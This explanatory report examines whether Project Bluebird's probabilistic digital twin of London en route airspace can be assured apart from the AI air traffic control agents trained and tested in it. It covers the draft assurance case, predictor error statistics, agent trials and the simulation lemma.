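# Can a digital twin be assured separately from the AI agents trained and tested in it?

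## What do digital twin, AI agent and assurance mean here?

A digital twin is a virtual representation of a particular real system, such as an aircraft engine, a building or a stretch of airspace. Its operators keep it up to date with data from that system, and it can predict how the system will behave. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use twins to train and test software before it acts on the real system. Both the twin and the software need assurance, which means giving justified grounds for confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety or accuracy. Engineers have not settled whether they can assure each one separately.

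*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, built it to train and evaluate AI air traffic controllers. The airspace is divided into 32 basic blocks called sectors, and a user picks one or more to simulate. Outside the chosen sectors, aircraft follow their recorded tracks. Once an aircraft enters one, the twin computes its movement and an AI agent directs it with much the same instructions a human controller would use, such as to fly straight to a waypoint, turn left by a given number of degrees, descend to a given level, change speed or contact the next sector. The agent normally has to keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

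Suppose one assessor has certified the twin because its simulated aircraft move as real ones do, and another has certified the agent because it kept traffic apart through several hundred simulated hours. These two certificates may not be enough to certify the pair. The agent's certificate rests on tests inside the twin, so any serious fault in the twin undermines that certificate too. The twin's certificate rests on flights that human controllers directed, and the agent may direct aircraft differently. The pair might also show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that checks on the separate components did not reveal. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for the London twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, after assuming that the twin can be assured apart from each agent, an approach called separate assurance here. Joint assurance treats one named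 agent and one named version of the twin as a single system.

### Twins, simulations and recordings

The UK government's *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) sets a strict standard. A twin must correspond to a single known physical entity and match it to a known tolerance, without running consistently high or low. Data must be able to flow in both directions between the entity and the twin, fast enough for the decisions at hand. The builders must also state the twin's validation envelope (the range of conditions in which it is valid) and the assumptions about what it leaves out. For example, a twin of a car's brakes may ignore collisions if its assumptions record the omission.

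The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) traces the term "digital twin" to planning work at NASA around 2010. Many researchers cite its definition, in which a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, continually takes in data from that system, can make predictions, and informs decisions that have value.

An ordinary simulation need not meet most of this. For example, a training sector with invented routes represents no actual airspace, and nobody has to update it when real routes change. A recording preserves what happened in one real place but cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Replay means showing recorded movements that do not react to what the agent does. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving agent in this way, with other road users following their recorded paths whatever the learning car does. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) gives this lack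 of reaction as one of the main reasons developers need simulation. In a closed loop, the agent's actions change what it observes next. The London twin uses a closed loop inside the simulated sector and replay around it. An incoming aircraft will therefore reach the sector boundary at its recorded time even if the agent has let traffic build up there, although a real neighbouring controller would probably notice the build-up.

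Whether the London system counts as a digital twin depends on the definition. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) reserves the term for systems with automatic links that can run in both directions, and calls a system with only a one-way link from the physical system a digital shadow. Keane and colleagues describe even the handling of one-way live data as still in development, so by that definition their system is at most a shadow. The 2023 ISO definition, quoted in *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026), requires only data connections that let the physical and digital states converge at an appropriate rate. This looser definition is more useful here. For assurance, the updating itself matters more than the choice of definition, because every update changes what was certified. The National Academies therefore expect that twins may need continual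 validation.

### Agents, policies and reinforcement learning

An AI agent is software that observes a situation and chooses or proposes actions. Pepper and colleagues use the term for any AI-based support for directing air traffic, from a tool that points out a conflict to a system with real authority over aircraft. Some of the agents developed in their twin follow hand-written rules, some search for the most efficient plan that satisfies safety constraints, and some use machine learning.

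An agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In a rules-based agent, an assessor can read part of the policy directly, such as the rule "if two aircraft at the same level will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, turn one of them right by ten degrees". In a learned agent, the policy is usually encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, so an assessor can see what the agent does but can't easily tell why.

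Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. The agent observes the traffic and issues an instruction, the twin computes what happens next, and a scoring rule returns a reward, perhaps a small bonus for a direct route and a large penalty for two aircraft coming too close. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that instructions which led to high rewards become more likely. If π is the policy and r₁, r₂, …, r_T are the rewards over one session, training tries to raise the expected total

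J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

The expectation E is an average over the sessions that the twin generates. Whoever deploys the agent cares about the same average over real traffic, which is not available during training. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes this kind of training as frequent, short requests for small amounts of simulated data. According to Pepper and colleagues, it takes many thousands of simulated hours. Their twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. At 50 times, 10,000 hours of traffic take a little over eight days. With real traffic they would take more than a year, and an agent still in training would be controlling the aircraft.

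### Accuracy without fidelity

Keane and colleagues define accuracy as how closely the twin matches measured data, and fidelity as how realistically it represents the airspace. Accuracy requires a metric and, usually, a threshold. Fidelity is broader and includes completeness (whether all the relevant components are present), resolution (whether each has enough detail) and plausibility (whether anything violates physics or expected behaviour).

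A twin can have the first property without the second. When a controller instructs a pilot to fly faster than a given speed, the London twin treats this as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. If pilots in the recorded data nearly always stayed close to the stated minimum, the simulated positions would match the radar tracks well, and the twin would score high on accuracy. But its simulated pilots still couldn't choose to fly faster than the minimum, as real pilots can. An agent could give this instruction thousands of times in the twin without the aircraft ever catching up with slower traffic because its pilot chose a higher speed.

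Usage varies between sources. The UK government's *Digital twin (easy-read version)* (2025) defines fidelity as how closely a model matches reality, which covers both ideas. Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, point out that an exact replica is not always necessary or desirable, and that a twin should fit its purpose. Claims of either kind hold only within an operational domain, the range of conditions in which the twin or agent is supposed to work. For the real airspace in the London twin, that domain is civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet.

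### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim to sub-claims, assumptions and evidence. Engineers of safety-critical systems have written such cases for decades. In Keane and colleagues' version, the top-level claim is called the goal claim, and the context specifies the system, environment and uses it covers. A strategy groups the claims beneath it but is not itself a claim. For example, one strategy in the London case groups the claims about the trajectory predictor, the part of the twin that computes where an aircraft will go. Property claims are narrower, testable statements about particular features, and evidence is the test result or document that supports them. An assumption is something the argument takes for granted. A justification explains a choice, such as why the team picked one metric over another.

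A miniature case, adapted from their treatment of the Boeing 737-800, fits in four lines:

1. Goal claim, with context: the twin of London's en route sectors has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for training and testing AI agents.
2. Property claim, under the strategy for the trajectory predictor: simulated descents of the Boeing 737-800 show the same spread of behaviour as real ones.
3. Evidence: for the time an aircraft takes to reach the bottom of its descent, the simulated flights and a held-out set of real flights differ by a Wasserstein distance of 31.8 seconds.
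4. Assumption, with justification: this time is a relevant quantity, because controllers rely on predictions of when an aircraft will occupy a given level.

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the simulated times to make their distribution match the real one. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 3.5 nautical miles in 31.8 seconds, but this is only a rough guide to scale because the measure compares two populations of flights, not each prediction with its own flight. Keane and colleagues set no threshold for an acceptable distance. The industry's standard performance model produces only a single descent profile from a given level, so it offers no spread to compare against, and they judge that any threshold would depend heavily on the data for each aircraft type.

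The miniature case refers to agents only indirectly, through the phrase about intended uses in the goal claim, so "sufficient" has to mean sufficient for whatever any agent might do. For example, an agent that times its instructions very finely may depend on how quickly pilots respond. Without a property claim about response times, the case doesn't support using the twin with that agent, however good the evidence on descents is. A joint case would name the agent in the goal claim and would need evidence from the twin and the agent running together.

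### What a false certificate costs

If a certificate overstates the twin's accuracy or fidelity, the damage depends on whether the twin is used to train the agent, test it or make live predictions for it.

When an agent is trained in a digital twin, the twin supplies the experience from which it learns. Liu and David warn that the gap between simulation and reality then carries over into the trained agent. The flaw stays in the agent's policy even after the developers switch off or repair the twin. If an independent test catches the problem, they have to retrain the agent.

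A digital twin used as a test bench evaluates an agent's policy without changing it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes this use, assessing agents with an adapted version of the initial course for human controllers. If the twin's certificate is false, an unsafe agent may pass the test, or a capable one may be sent back for needless work. The first error is more serious because the test may be the last barrier before the agent handles live traffic. It is also more likely when the same twin is used for training and testing, because a habit the agent learned from a flaw in the twin will look fine in a test with the same flaw. Keane and colleagues propose holding back some sectors or time periods for testing. This is a sensible way to check whether the agent has merely memorised its exercises, but it won't reveal an error in the trajectory predictor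 if training and testing both use that predictor.

The live predictor is a twin that the agent uses in operation to predict where an aircraft will go if the agent issues a given instruction. The London twin has a mode for this that returns the single most likely trajectory to an agent or a human controller, although Pepper and colleagues place live deployment of agents outside the scope of their work. In this role, a wrong prediction can affect a real aircraft through the agent's next instruction, with no test in between. Keane and colleagues suggest that the twin could monitor whether live data stay within its operational domain and alert the agent when they do not, so that the agent can hand back control. This would help in unfamiliar conditions, but it would not detect prediction errors inside the domain.

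The UK government's definition also bars a twin from being an integral part of its real counterpart's control system. The twin may inform that system, but the system must still function safely, if less well, without the connection. Anyone who wants an agent to consult the twin before every instruction would therefore have to show that the agent can keep aircraft apart when the twin fails, and the twin's own certificate contains no evidence of this.

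## How did Project Bluebird assure its airspace twin, and what did it assume about the agents?

Project Bluebird's researchers have drafted an assurance case for their airspace twin but do not claim to have assured it. Their three papers from January 2026 describe the twin, set out the draft case and report the first graded tests of AI agents inside the twin. Keane and colleagues present the draft as a guide to the evidence the team still has to produce and the thresholds that evidence must meet. The researchers assumed they could assure the twin separately from each agent, but none of their published results tests that assumption. The most detailed statistics on the twin's accuracy come from real airspace, whereas instructors examined the agents in an invented training sector, where the twin uses a different trajectory predictor.

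### How the twin moves an aircraft

NATS, which provides en route air traffic control in the UK, built the twin with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners had records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar tracks, flight plans, weather and clearances (controllers' instructions to pilots). Pepper and colleagues describe a standard interface that lets any agent connect to the twin. Developers have built five mature agents with the twin. Some information stays hidden from the agent, as it would in reality. For example, the agent receives a wind forecast, while a separate "true" wind moves the aircraft.

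For real sectors, the trajectory predictor starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), the industry's standard performance model, which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL maintains. BADA treats flight as an energy budget. In slightly simplified form, an aircraft gains or loses height h at the rate

dh/dt = f(M) · (T − D) · V / (m·g),

where T is thrust, D is drag, V is speed through the air, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor f(M) is the share of energy that goes into height instead of speed. In a descent the engines are near idle, so drag exceeds thrust and the rate is negative. BADA has one drag curve and one speed schedule for each aircraft type, which is why it produces only one descent profile from a given level.

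Real descents vary a great deal. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025), in *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, replaced BADA's drag and speed with curves learned from 116,066 descents over England and Wales. Aircraft do not report their drag, so the researchers solved the equation above for D, using recorded speeds and descent rates. They then wrote the drag at height h as

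D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average drag curve, each φ is a typical way flights differ from the average, and each weight α sets how much a given flight differs in that way. A similar formula gives the speed. For each simulated aircraft, the twin draws new weights at random from a distribution fitted to the recorded flights. Setting every weight to zero gives the most likely trajectory.

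Hodgkin and colleagues built this model for aircraft that descend freely, without instructions about speed, rate of descent or where to level off. They also discarded any simulated curve that, at any height, fell below 95% of the lowest value in the training data for that height or rose above 105% of the highest. Both choices keep the simulated descents plausible. But an agent in the twin can tell a descending aircraft to change speed or reach a level by a given waypoint, and statistics on free descents don't help much in judging whether the twin simulates the response correctly.

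### Four strategies and eleven claims

The team wrote its assurance case with Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method with an open-source web tool. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins* (2024) applies the method to twins in general. TEA is meant to help researchers, who rarely write assurance cases, and to extend such cases beyond safety to qualities such as fairness and explainability. Keane and colleagues chose accuracy and fidelity as their goal because the twin is currently used for research and development. They write that a safety case would be paramount for operational use, with stricter thresholds and a deliberate search for ways the system could fail.

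Their argument has four strategies, each with its own standard of comparison.

| Strategy | Main comparison | Property claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | 1. The data are relevant and complete enough. 2. The data are accurate and intact enough. |
| Virtual environment | Data from the pipeline | 3. The twin represents real data well enough. 4. It replays recorded flights accurately enough. 5. It generates good enough synthetic scenarios. |
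| Trajectory predictor | Replayed flights | 6. The training predictor matches the college simulator. 7. The most likely trajectories match real ones. 8. The spread of trajectories reflects real uncertainty. |
| AI agents | The standards for human controllers | 9. The connection to the agents is accurate and reliable. 10. Key performance metrics can be used to assess the agents. 11. The agents can explain their plans. |

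This arrangement helps the team locate an error. If a simulated aircraft starts to descend two minutes before the real one did, the cause may be the data, because the operational system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now". The team corrects for this by using the radar track to see how long the pilot waited. The cause may also be the virtual environment, which samples positions every six seconds and does not yet support holding patterns or conditional clearances. The developers should attribute the error to the predictor only if both the data and the environment are sound.

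The drawback is that each strategy depends on the ones before it. If the pipeline misses a mislabelled clearance, a correct predictor will look wrong. The results for agents depend on everything above them in the table, and Keane and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the twin. Separate assurance also requires that the evidence for the twin not depend on which agent is using it.

Claims 9 to 11 already make that doubtful. Claim 9 is the easiest of the three to separate from any one agent. It requires messages to arrive complete, correctly timestamped and ideally within one six-second radar cycle. Engineers could test most of this with a dummy program that sends valid clearances.

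Claim 10 is worded as a claim about the twin, which has to calculate the metrics, but in their explanation of it Keane and colleagues write that an agent must meet the same standards as human controllers, in both the training sector and the real ones, and must keep aircraft separated at all times. On that reading, a bad agent would count against the twin, even though a faithful twin ought to expose bad agents. Claim 11 needs new evidence for every agent, because a rules-based agent may plan only its next instruction while a search-based one plans the whole flight. Keane and colleagues accept that, for each agent, they would have to assure the choice of aircraft that the display marks as relevant to a decision.

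Agents also appear earlier in the argument, under claim 5, where a large language model turns a written request into a traffic scenario. One sub-claim is that users can control these scenarios well enough to make them useful to agents. The team tested GPT-5 on requests that varied the routes, the length of the scenario and the number of aircraft, from 2 to 30. The model reached the team's pass mark of 100% for non-interacting traffic once an automatic loop fed its mistakes back to it. This is good evidence that GPT-5 follows the request. A separate sub-claim is that the resulting traffic resembles real traffic, and for this the team describes methods but gives no result.

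### How accurate is the predictor?

Pepper and colleagues took one week of real traffic, starting on 1 July 2019, and gave the twin the recorded positions, routes and clearances. They then compared the twin's most likely trajectories with what the aircraft actually did, and repeated the exercise with BADA. For descending Boeing 737-800s the mean absolute errors were:

| Quantity | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
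| Calibrated airspeed (knots) | 16.77 | 22.95 |
| Rate of climb or descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, and calibrated airspeed is roughly what the pilot reads on the instruments. Compared with the standard model, the twin cut the error by 27% for speed and 44% for descent rate. The remaining error is still large for a controller. An aircraft that descended 566 feet per minute faster than predicted would be 566 feet below its predicted height after one minute, which is more than half of the 1,000-foot vertical separation.

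The same descent model looks much better in another test. Hodgkin and colleagues compared simulated and recorded averages over many flights at the height where pilots switch from one way of measuring speed to another. For the 737-800, the average simulated speed was within 0.8 knots of the average recorded speed, compared with 27.0 knots for BADA. The model is therefore accurate on average, but it can't predict much about an individual flight because it doesn't have that flight's weight or airline procedures. The week of traffic also included flights under many kinds of clearances. Pepper and colleagues list the lack of aircraft-specific adjustment as a limitation and are working on it.

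For training, the twin mainly needs to reproduce the spread of real flights, and two statistics measure this. Let F(t) be the share of real descents that finish within t seconds and G(t) the same share for simulated ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves,

KS = max |F(t) − G(t)|.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for the 737-800's time to the bottom of descent is 0.158. This means that at some duration, the shares of real and simulated descents that have finished differ by about 16 percentage points. For example, half of the real descents might have finished but only 34% of the simulated ones. The Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the two curves, which here is 31.8 seconds. The team reports both because a model could have a small Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and a large Wasserstein distance if a few flights took far too long. Neither measure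 has an agreed threshold, so Keane and colleagues look at whether the distributions appear similar and whether later versions of the model do better.

Project Bluebird could probably already model descents better on some measures. Keane and colleagues fit the weights with a Gaussian distribution, whereas Hodgkin and colleagues also tried a normalising flow, a more flexible neural method. For the 737-800's speed at the changeover height, the flow reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from 0.15 to 0.08, but the Gaussian matched the slowest descents more closely. In the data, some 737s start down slowly and then steepen, which neither model reproduced. An agent would probably never meet this slow start in training, which matters if it clears another aircraft through a level just after a 737 should have left it.

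#### Was the test week held out?

The descent model's training data came from July to September 2019, a period that includes the test week of 1 July. Hodgkin and colleagues kept back 20% of their flights for testing, and the distances above come from those flights. But none of the papers states that the team kept the test week out of training, so some flights in the error table may also have been in the training data.

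The overlap probably makes the result look only slightly better than it should. The most likely trajectory uses one average curve per aircraft type, and about 33,000 Boeing descents went into that average, so a single week out of thirteen could not change it much. A bigger problem is that the training and test data come from the same summer and the same airspace. BADA lacks this local advantage because its makers calibrate it for use worldwide. A week from the following winter, or from 2025, would be a harder and more informative test, and the team has the records to run it.

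### Replaying the trainees' exercises

For its training sector, Medway, the twin replaces the probabilistic model with a copy of the predictor from the simulator at NATS's training college, where new controllers take a five-month initial course. Pepper and colleagues checked the copy on the 31 practice exercises from the college's assessment course. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times on the college simulator, issuing different clearances each time. The researchers started the twin from the same positions, issued the same clearances at the same moments and measured every six seconds how far each aircraft in the twin was from the same aircraft in the college simulator.

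College instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically would hardly affect the conflicts built into an exercise. Average errors in all 31 exercises were well within both limits, but an average over every aircraft, moment and run can hide individual failures. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues) gives figures by aircraft for the three exercises used to examine agents. Every aircraft met the limits in one exercise, but 2.1% failed in another and 7.9% in the third. The team inspected those aircraft by hand to confirm that their errors neither created nor removed a conflict. This was sensible because the limits are half of the separation standards. Two aircraft could each be just under 2.5 nautical miles out of place and end up almost 5 nautical miles closer together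 than in the original run.

Human trainees issued every clearance in these checks. The replays cover 32 different attempts at each exercise, including some poor ones, so they test the predictor under more varied control than a single recording would. However, an agent such as Hawk or Falcon might use the same instructions in combinations or at moments that no trainee tried.

### Hawk and Falcon

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on Medway. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon treats each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for efficient plans that satisfy the safety rules. The developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the team held back the exam exercises.

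Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read all the reports and gave a final grade in four areas. The assessment did not cover communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass. The team tested both agents in January 2025 and a revised Hawk in August.

| Agent and trial | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
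|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Coordination means handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level. Falcon did well at this because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Hawk missed some exit levels in January. Its developers used the instructors' comments to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level. Neither agent passed overall, because a trainee needs a satisfactory grade in all areas.

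The safety grades may look odd, because the assessor found no loss of separation in any of Falcon's exercises. The assessor also recorded that Hawk maintained separation, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The college teaches controllers to issue clearances that remain safe even if they never speak to the aircraft again. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A controller can first clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and let it climb further only once the two have passed. An agent might instead clear it all the way up and plan to turn it a minute later. If the turn comes in time, the aircraft stay apart, but their safety depends on a turn that a radio failure could prevent or a slow pilot could delay.

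A simple count of separation losses in the twin would have been zero for both agents. The college simulator also moves aircraft without the random variation in performance found in real traffic, so a plan with very little margin can succeed there every time. Keane and colleagues include a stricter metric under claim 10, which checks whether aircraft would remain separated if the agent took no further action, with wide allowances for uncertainty. For now, though, the published judgement on safety is based on human instructors' assessments.

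Those instructors agreed with one another moderately well. At least seven of them independently scored each of 19 recorded scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. Their scores were about as consistent for agents as for humans. The grades are therefore reasonable evidence about how the agents behave in Medway, but not yet about how they would behave in real London sectors, with the probabilistic predictor and real routes.

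One problem in the first trial is hard to assign to a single component. In an account published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, the project team attributed one agent's difficulties to a lack of processing power rather than to its method or logic. An assessor who examined the agent's plans without a time limit might have approved them. The problem appeared when the agent had to produce those plans in real time, which depends on the agent, its computer and the pace of the simulation.

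### The assumption of separate assurance

In their closing discussion, Keane and colleagues ask whether they can assure the twin separately from each agent and answer, "We have assumed that this is the case". They add that deploying a particular agent with the twin as a single system may need its own assurance case. Pepper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether to assure the two separately or jointly. As a first step, they evaluate the twin alone and leave its interaction with agents to later work.

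Assuring the twin separately from the agents is practical because the twin is supposed to serve any agent that can use its interface. With five agents and four releases of the twin a year, a complete joint case for every combination would mean twenty cases a year. But this convenience doesn't show that the twin can be assured separately. The assurance case includes written justifications for other assumptions, for instance in the choice of airspeed as a quantity to test, but none for this one.

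The paper gives two reasons why this assumption might fail. One is that the twin and the agents might show "emergent behaviour arising from their interaction". The paper gives no example of such behaviour, and none of its eleven claims requires the team to look for it. The agent trials might have revealed some, but they were meant to grade agents against a human syllabus, and the instructors' reports do not separate the agent's own faults from those that arise from the agent and twin together.

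The other reason concerns synthetic data. Keane and colleagues write that it is not clear how to separate the truthfulness of such data completely from the agents trained on it. They do not elaborate, but their scenario generator may illustrate the problem. GPT-5 places aircraft on a simplified grid whose points are 20 nautical miles apart, and the software then converts this into detailed airspace. Suppose the converted scenarios still contained too many conflicts at certain regular spacings. A rules-based agent that calculates each conflict from scratch might be unaffected, while a learned agent could learn to rely on the pattern. The scenarios would then be realistic enough for the first agent but misleading for the second, so testing the scenarios alone could not show whether they were good enough.

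The twin and the agents are still harder to assure separately in one use that Pepper and colleagues propose. This would combine the airspace twin with agents that behave roughly like human controllers, to form a "Digital Twin of Air Traffic Control". Planners could use it to try out new routes or procedures at high speed before paying for trials with people. Accurately simulated aircraft and a competent agent would not be enough, because the combined system is the model of reality. The agent might handle a new route safely but quite differently from the controllers whose workload the planners want to predict. Only comparing the combined system with real, controlled traffic would show whether its forecasts are any good.

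TEA's website also has a case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, which sketches an assurance case for a learned Bluebird agent that recommends clearances to a human controller in a live sector. The case's goal is explainability, so it would accompany the twin's case on accuracy and fidelity. The case study describes a hypothetical trial and assumes the agent has already passed the adapted training course, though the published grades cover only Hawk and Falcon. The agent's case still depends on the twin, which supplies the training, the qualifying exam and continued checks during the trial. The case study also raises the question of how to deal with an agent trained on clean, complete simulated data that then receives late or missing radar information. The answer depends on both which defects the twin reproduced in training and how the agent learned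 to respond to them, so it can't be found by assessing either component alone.

### What the team planned next

Keane and colleagues planned a workshop for March 2026 with regulators, government bodies and experts in validating twins, hoping it would help with the gaps in their case, including the assurance of agents. They also intended to publish the complete assurance case on the TEA platform. Pepper and colleagues planned to release an open-source version of the twin in April. It is unclear whether the workshop produced any published conclusions about assuring the twin separately from the agents.

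The project's next major test was to be a live shadow trial, in which an agent receives real traffic data but the aircraft follow a human controller's instructions instead of the agent's. Aerospace America reported that the partners planned the trial for 2026. It is also unclear whether the trial has taken place.

Christopher Burr, who co-wrote the assurance case, is looking at what happens after a twin enters service. In Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre to accelerate digital twin innovation*, he describes DARTER, a project that aims to let operators and regulators see in real time whether an air traffic control twin remains trustworthy. The project addresses a problem that Keane and colleagues leave open. Once live data continually update the twin, a check on its recent performance is always slightly out of date, and any forecast of its future accuracy needs assurance too.

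NATS (2026) announced in January that it had used BLADE, a platform developed from the Bluebird research, to assess applicants for trainee controller posts in autumn 2025. The draft assurance case covers training and testing AI agents, so it does not by itself support assessing people. An error in a simulated descent that makes no difference to Hawk might still confuse a human applicant or make the test easier.

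## Does accuracy on recorded data carry over to an agent that acts differently?

Accuracy on recorded data does not generally carry over to an agent that acts differently. A twin that reproduces recorded traffic well may still be wrong about instructions that controllers rarely gave, or gave only for reasons missing from the records. This matters for the London twin because Pepper and colleagues checked its predictions for real sectors on flights that human controllers had directed. The strongest formal argument for separate assurance is a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible agent. But the guarantee requires a twin that is nearly exact in every situation and for every instruction, and recorded data alone can't show that a twin is that accurate.

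### A guarantee for every agent

The guarantee is called the simulation lemma, and researchers usually credit it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. In the lemma, reality and the twin are two Markov decision processes. At each step of such a process, the agent acts and collects a reward, and the system moves to a random next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight gᵗ, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, no agent can score more than R_max/(1 − g) in total.

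Two numbers measure the twin's error. The reward error e_R is the largest difference between the twin's reward and the real one, over all states and actions. The transition error e_P is the largest total variation distance between the twin's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the twin gives a pilot a 3% chance of turning late and the real chance is 4%, the distance is at least 0.01.

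For any policy, the lemma limits the gap between the agent's expected score in the twin and in reality:

gap ≤ [e_R + g·e_P·R_max/(1 − g)] / (1 − g).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in an equivalent form, with the transition error measured on a scale twice as large.

The derivation follows the agent for a single step. Let D be the largest possible gap from any starting state. The first reward can be wrong by up to e_R. The twin and reality may then part ways over the next state, with a probability of at most e_P. The most this can cost is everything the agent could still earn, R_max/(1 − g), discounted by g because it comes one step later. If they agree on the next state, the agent continues from there with a gap of at most D, again discounted by g. Therefore

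D ≤ e_R + g·e_P·R_max/(1 − g) + g·D.

Moving g·D to the left and dividing by 1 − g gives the lemma.

The agent does not appear on the right-hand side, so one team could measure e_R and e_P while another tests the agent in the twin. If the agent scores 95 out of 100 in the twin and the lemma limits the gap between its scores in the twin and in reality to 1, its real score is at least 94. The same limit would apply to agents that nobody has built yet, as separate assurance requires.

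### How small the errors must be

Suppose g = 0.99 and R_max = 1, so that the highest possible total is 100. The twin's rewards are perfect, and its transition error is 0.01. The lemma gives

(0.99 × 0.01 × 1/0.01) / 0.01 = 99.

An agent with a perfect score of 100 in the twin could then score as little as 1 in reality, so the guarantee rules out almost no drop in performance.

Some of this is slack in the formula, because the derivation counts the last term, g·D, in full, although it applies only when the twin and reality have agreed on the next state. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) removes such slack and proves the tightest possible limit, which is about 50 with the numbers above. In a simple example that reaches this limit, the agent earns 1 at every step forever in the twin, while in reality each step carries a 1% chance of a failure that ends all further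 reward. The twin predicts a score of 100, and the real expected score is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

A 1% error per step can halve an agent's score. To guarantee a gap of no more than 1 point, even the tighter limit requires a transition error of about 0.0001. Longer tasks require still smaller errors. If each step is a six-second radar cycle, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about ten minutes. With a half-hour horizon, an error of 0.01 would make the original limit about three times the maximum score.

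Total variation is also a harsh measure for moving aircraft because it ignores the size of an error. If a twin with no randomness places an aircraft ten metres from its true position, the total variation is 1, the same as for an error of ten miles. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) therefore also derives a limit based on the Wasserstein distance, which grows with the size of the error. But the formula multiplies this distance by how steeply the agent's expected score changes between nearby states, which depends on the policy. A position error of a tenth of a mile would hardly affect an agent that keeps aircraft 8 nautical miles apart, but it could cause a loss of separation for an agent that aims for 5.05. To keep the guarantee independent of the agent, an assessor would have to fix a maximum steepness in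 advance and reject any agent that exceeds it.

### The errors that one agent meets

The lemma uses the twin's worst error anywhere, but an agent is affected only by the errors it encounters. The derivation also works with averages, so an assessor can replace e_R and e_P with the average errors over the states and actions that this agent visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version, with a somewhat larger constant, that weights errors by how often the agent visits each state and action in the simulator. Developers can record those visits without a real trial, but they still need to know the simulator's error at each state and action visited.

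Whether a twin is adequate depends on the agent. *Memphis* (2026), a case study of a simulated task built from an AI model's attempt at a real one, concludes this about its own simulator. It distinguishes estimation error, which occurs in situations that workers had observed, from coverage error, which occurs in situations they had never observed, where the simulator fills in details from assumed ranges. An agent from another model family may rely more on those filled-in details, which would make its score in the same simulator less trustworthy.

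An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a controller has two ways of getting an aircraft down to an agreed level before it leaves the sector. Action A starts the descent early. Action B keeps the aircraft high for longer and then brings it down steeply. In the records, controllers chose A 999 times in every 1,000 and B once. The twin predicts the results of A exactly. For B it predicts success 99% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. An audit that averages the twin's error over the records finds

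0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.29 = 0.00029.

That is about 0.03 of a percentage point, which most auditors would consider very good. With the same twin and the same audit, an agent that always picks A will do as well in reality as in the twin, but the success rate of an agent that always picks B will be 29 percentage points lower in reality than in the twin.

The coverage constant links the two figures. In Dann and colleagues' analysis, it limits the ratio of how often the agent takes an action in a given situation to how often the data contain that action in that situation. For the agent that always picks B, the constant is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and multiplying the audited error of 0.00029 by 1,000 gives the full loss of 0.29. If the records contain no example of B, the constant is infinite and the analysis gives no guarantee.

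An auditor could respond by checking each action separately. This would often work in an archive as large as that of NATS, because an instruction that controllers gave to one flight in a thousand would still appear 20,000 times in 20 million flights. Unusual combinations of action and situation are harder to check. Steep descents might be fairly common overall, but the records might include none for aircraft with a strong tailwind and another flight crossing just below, because no sensible controller would try one there.

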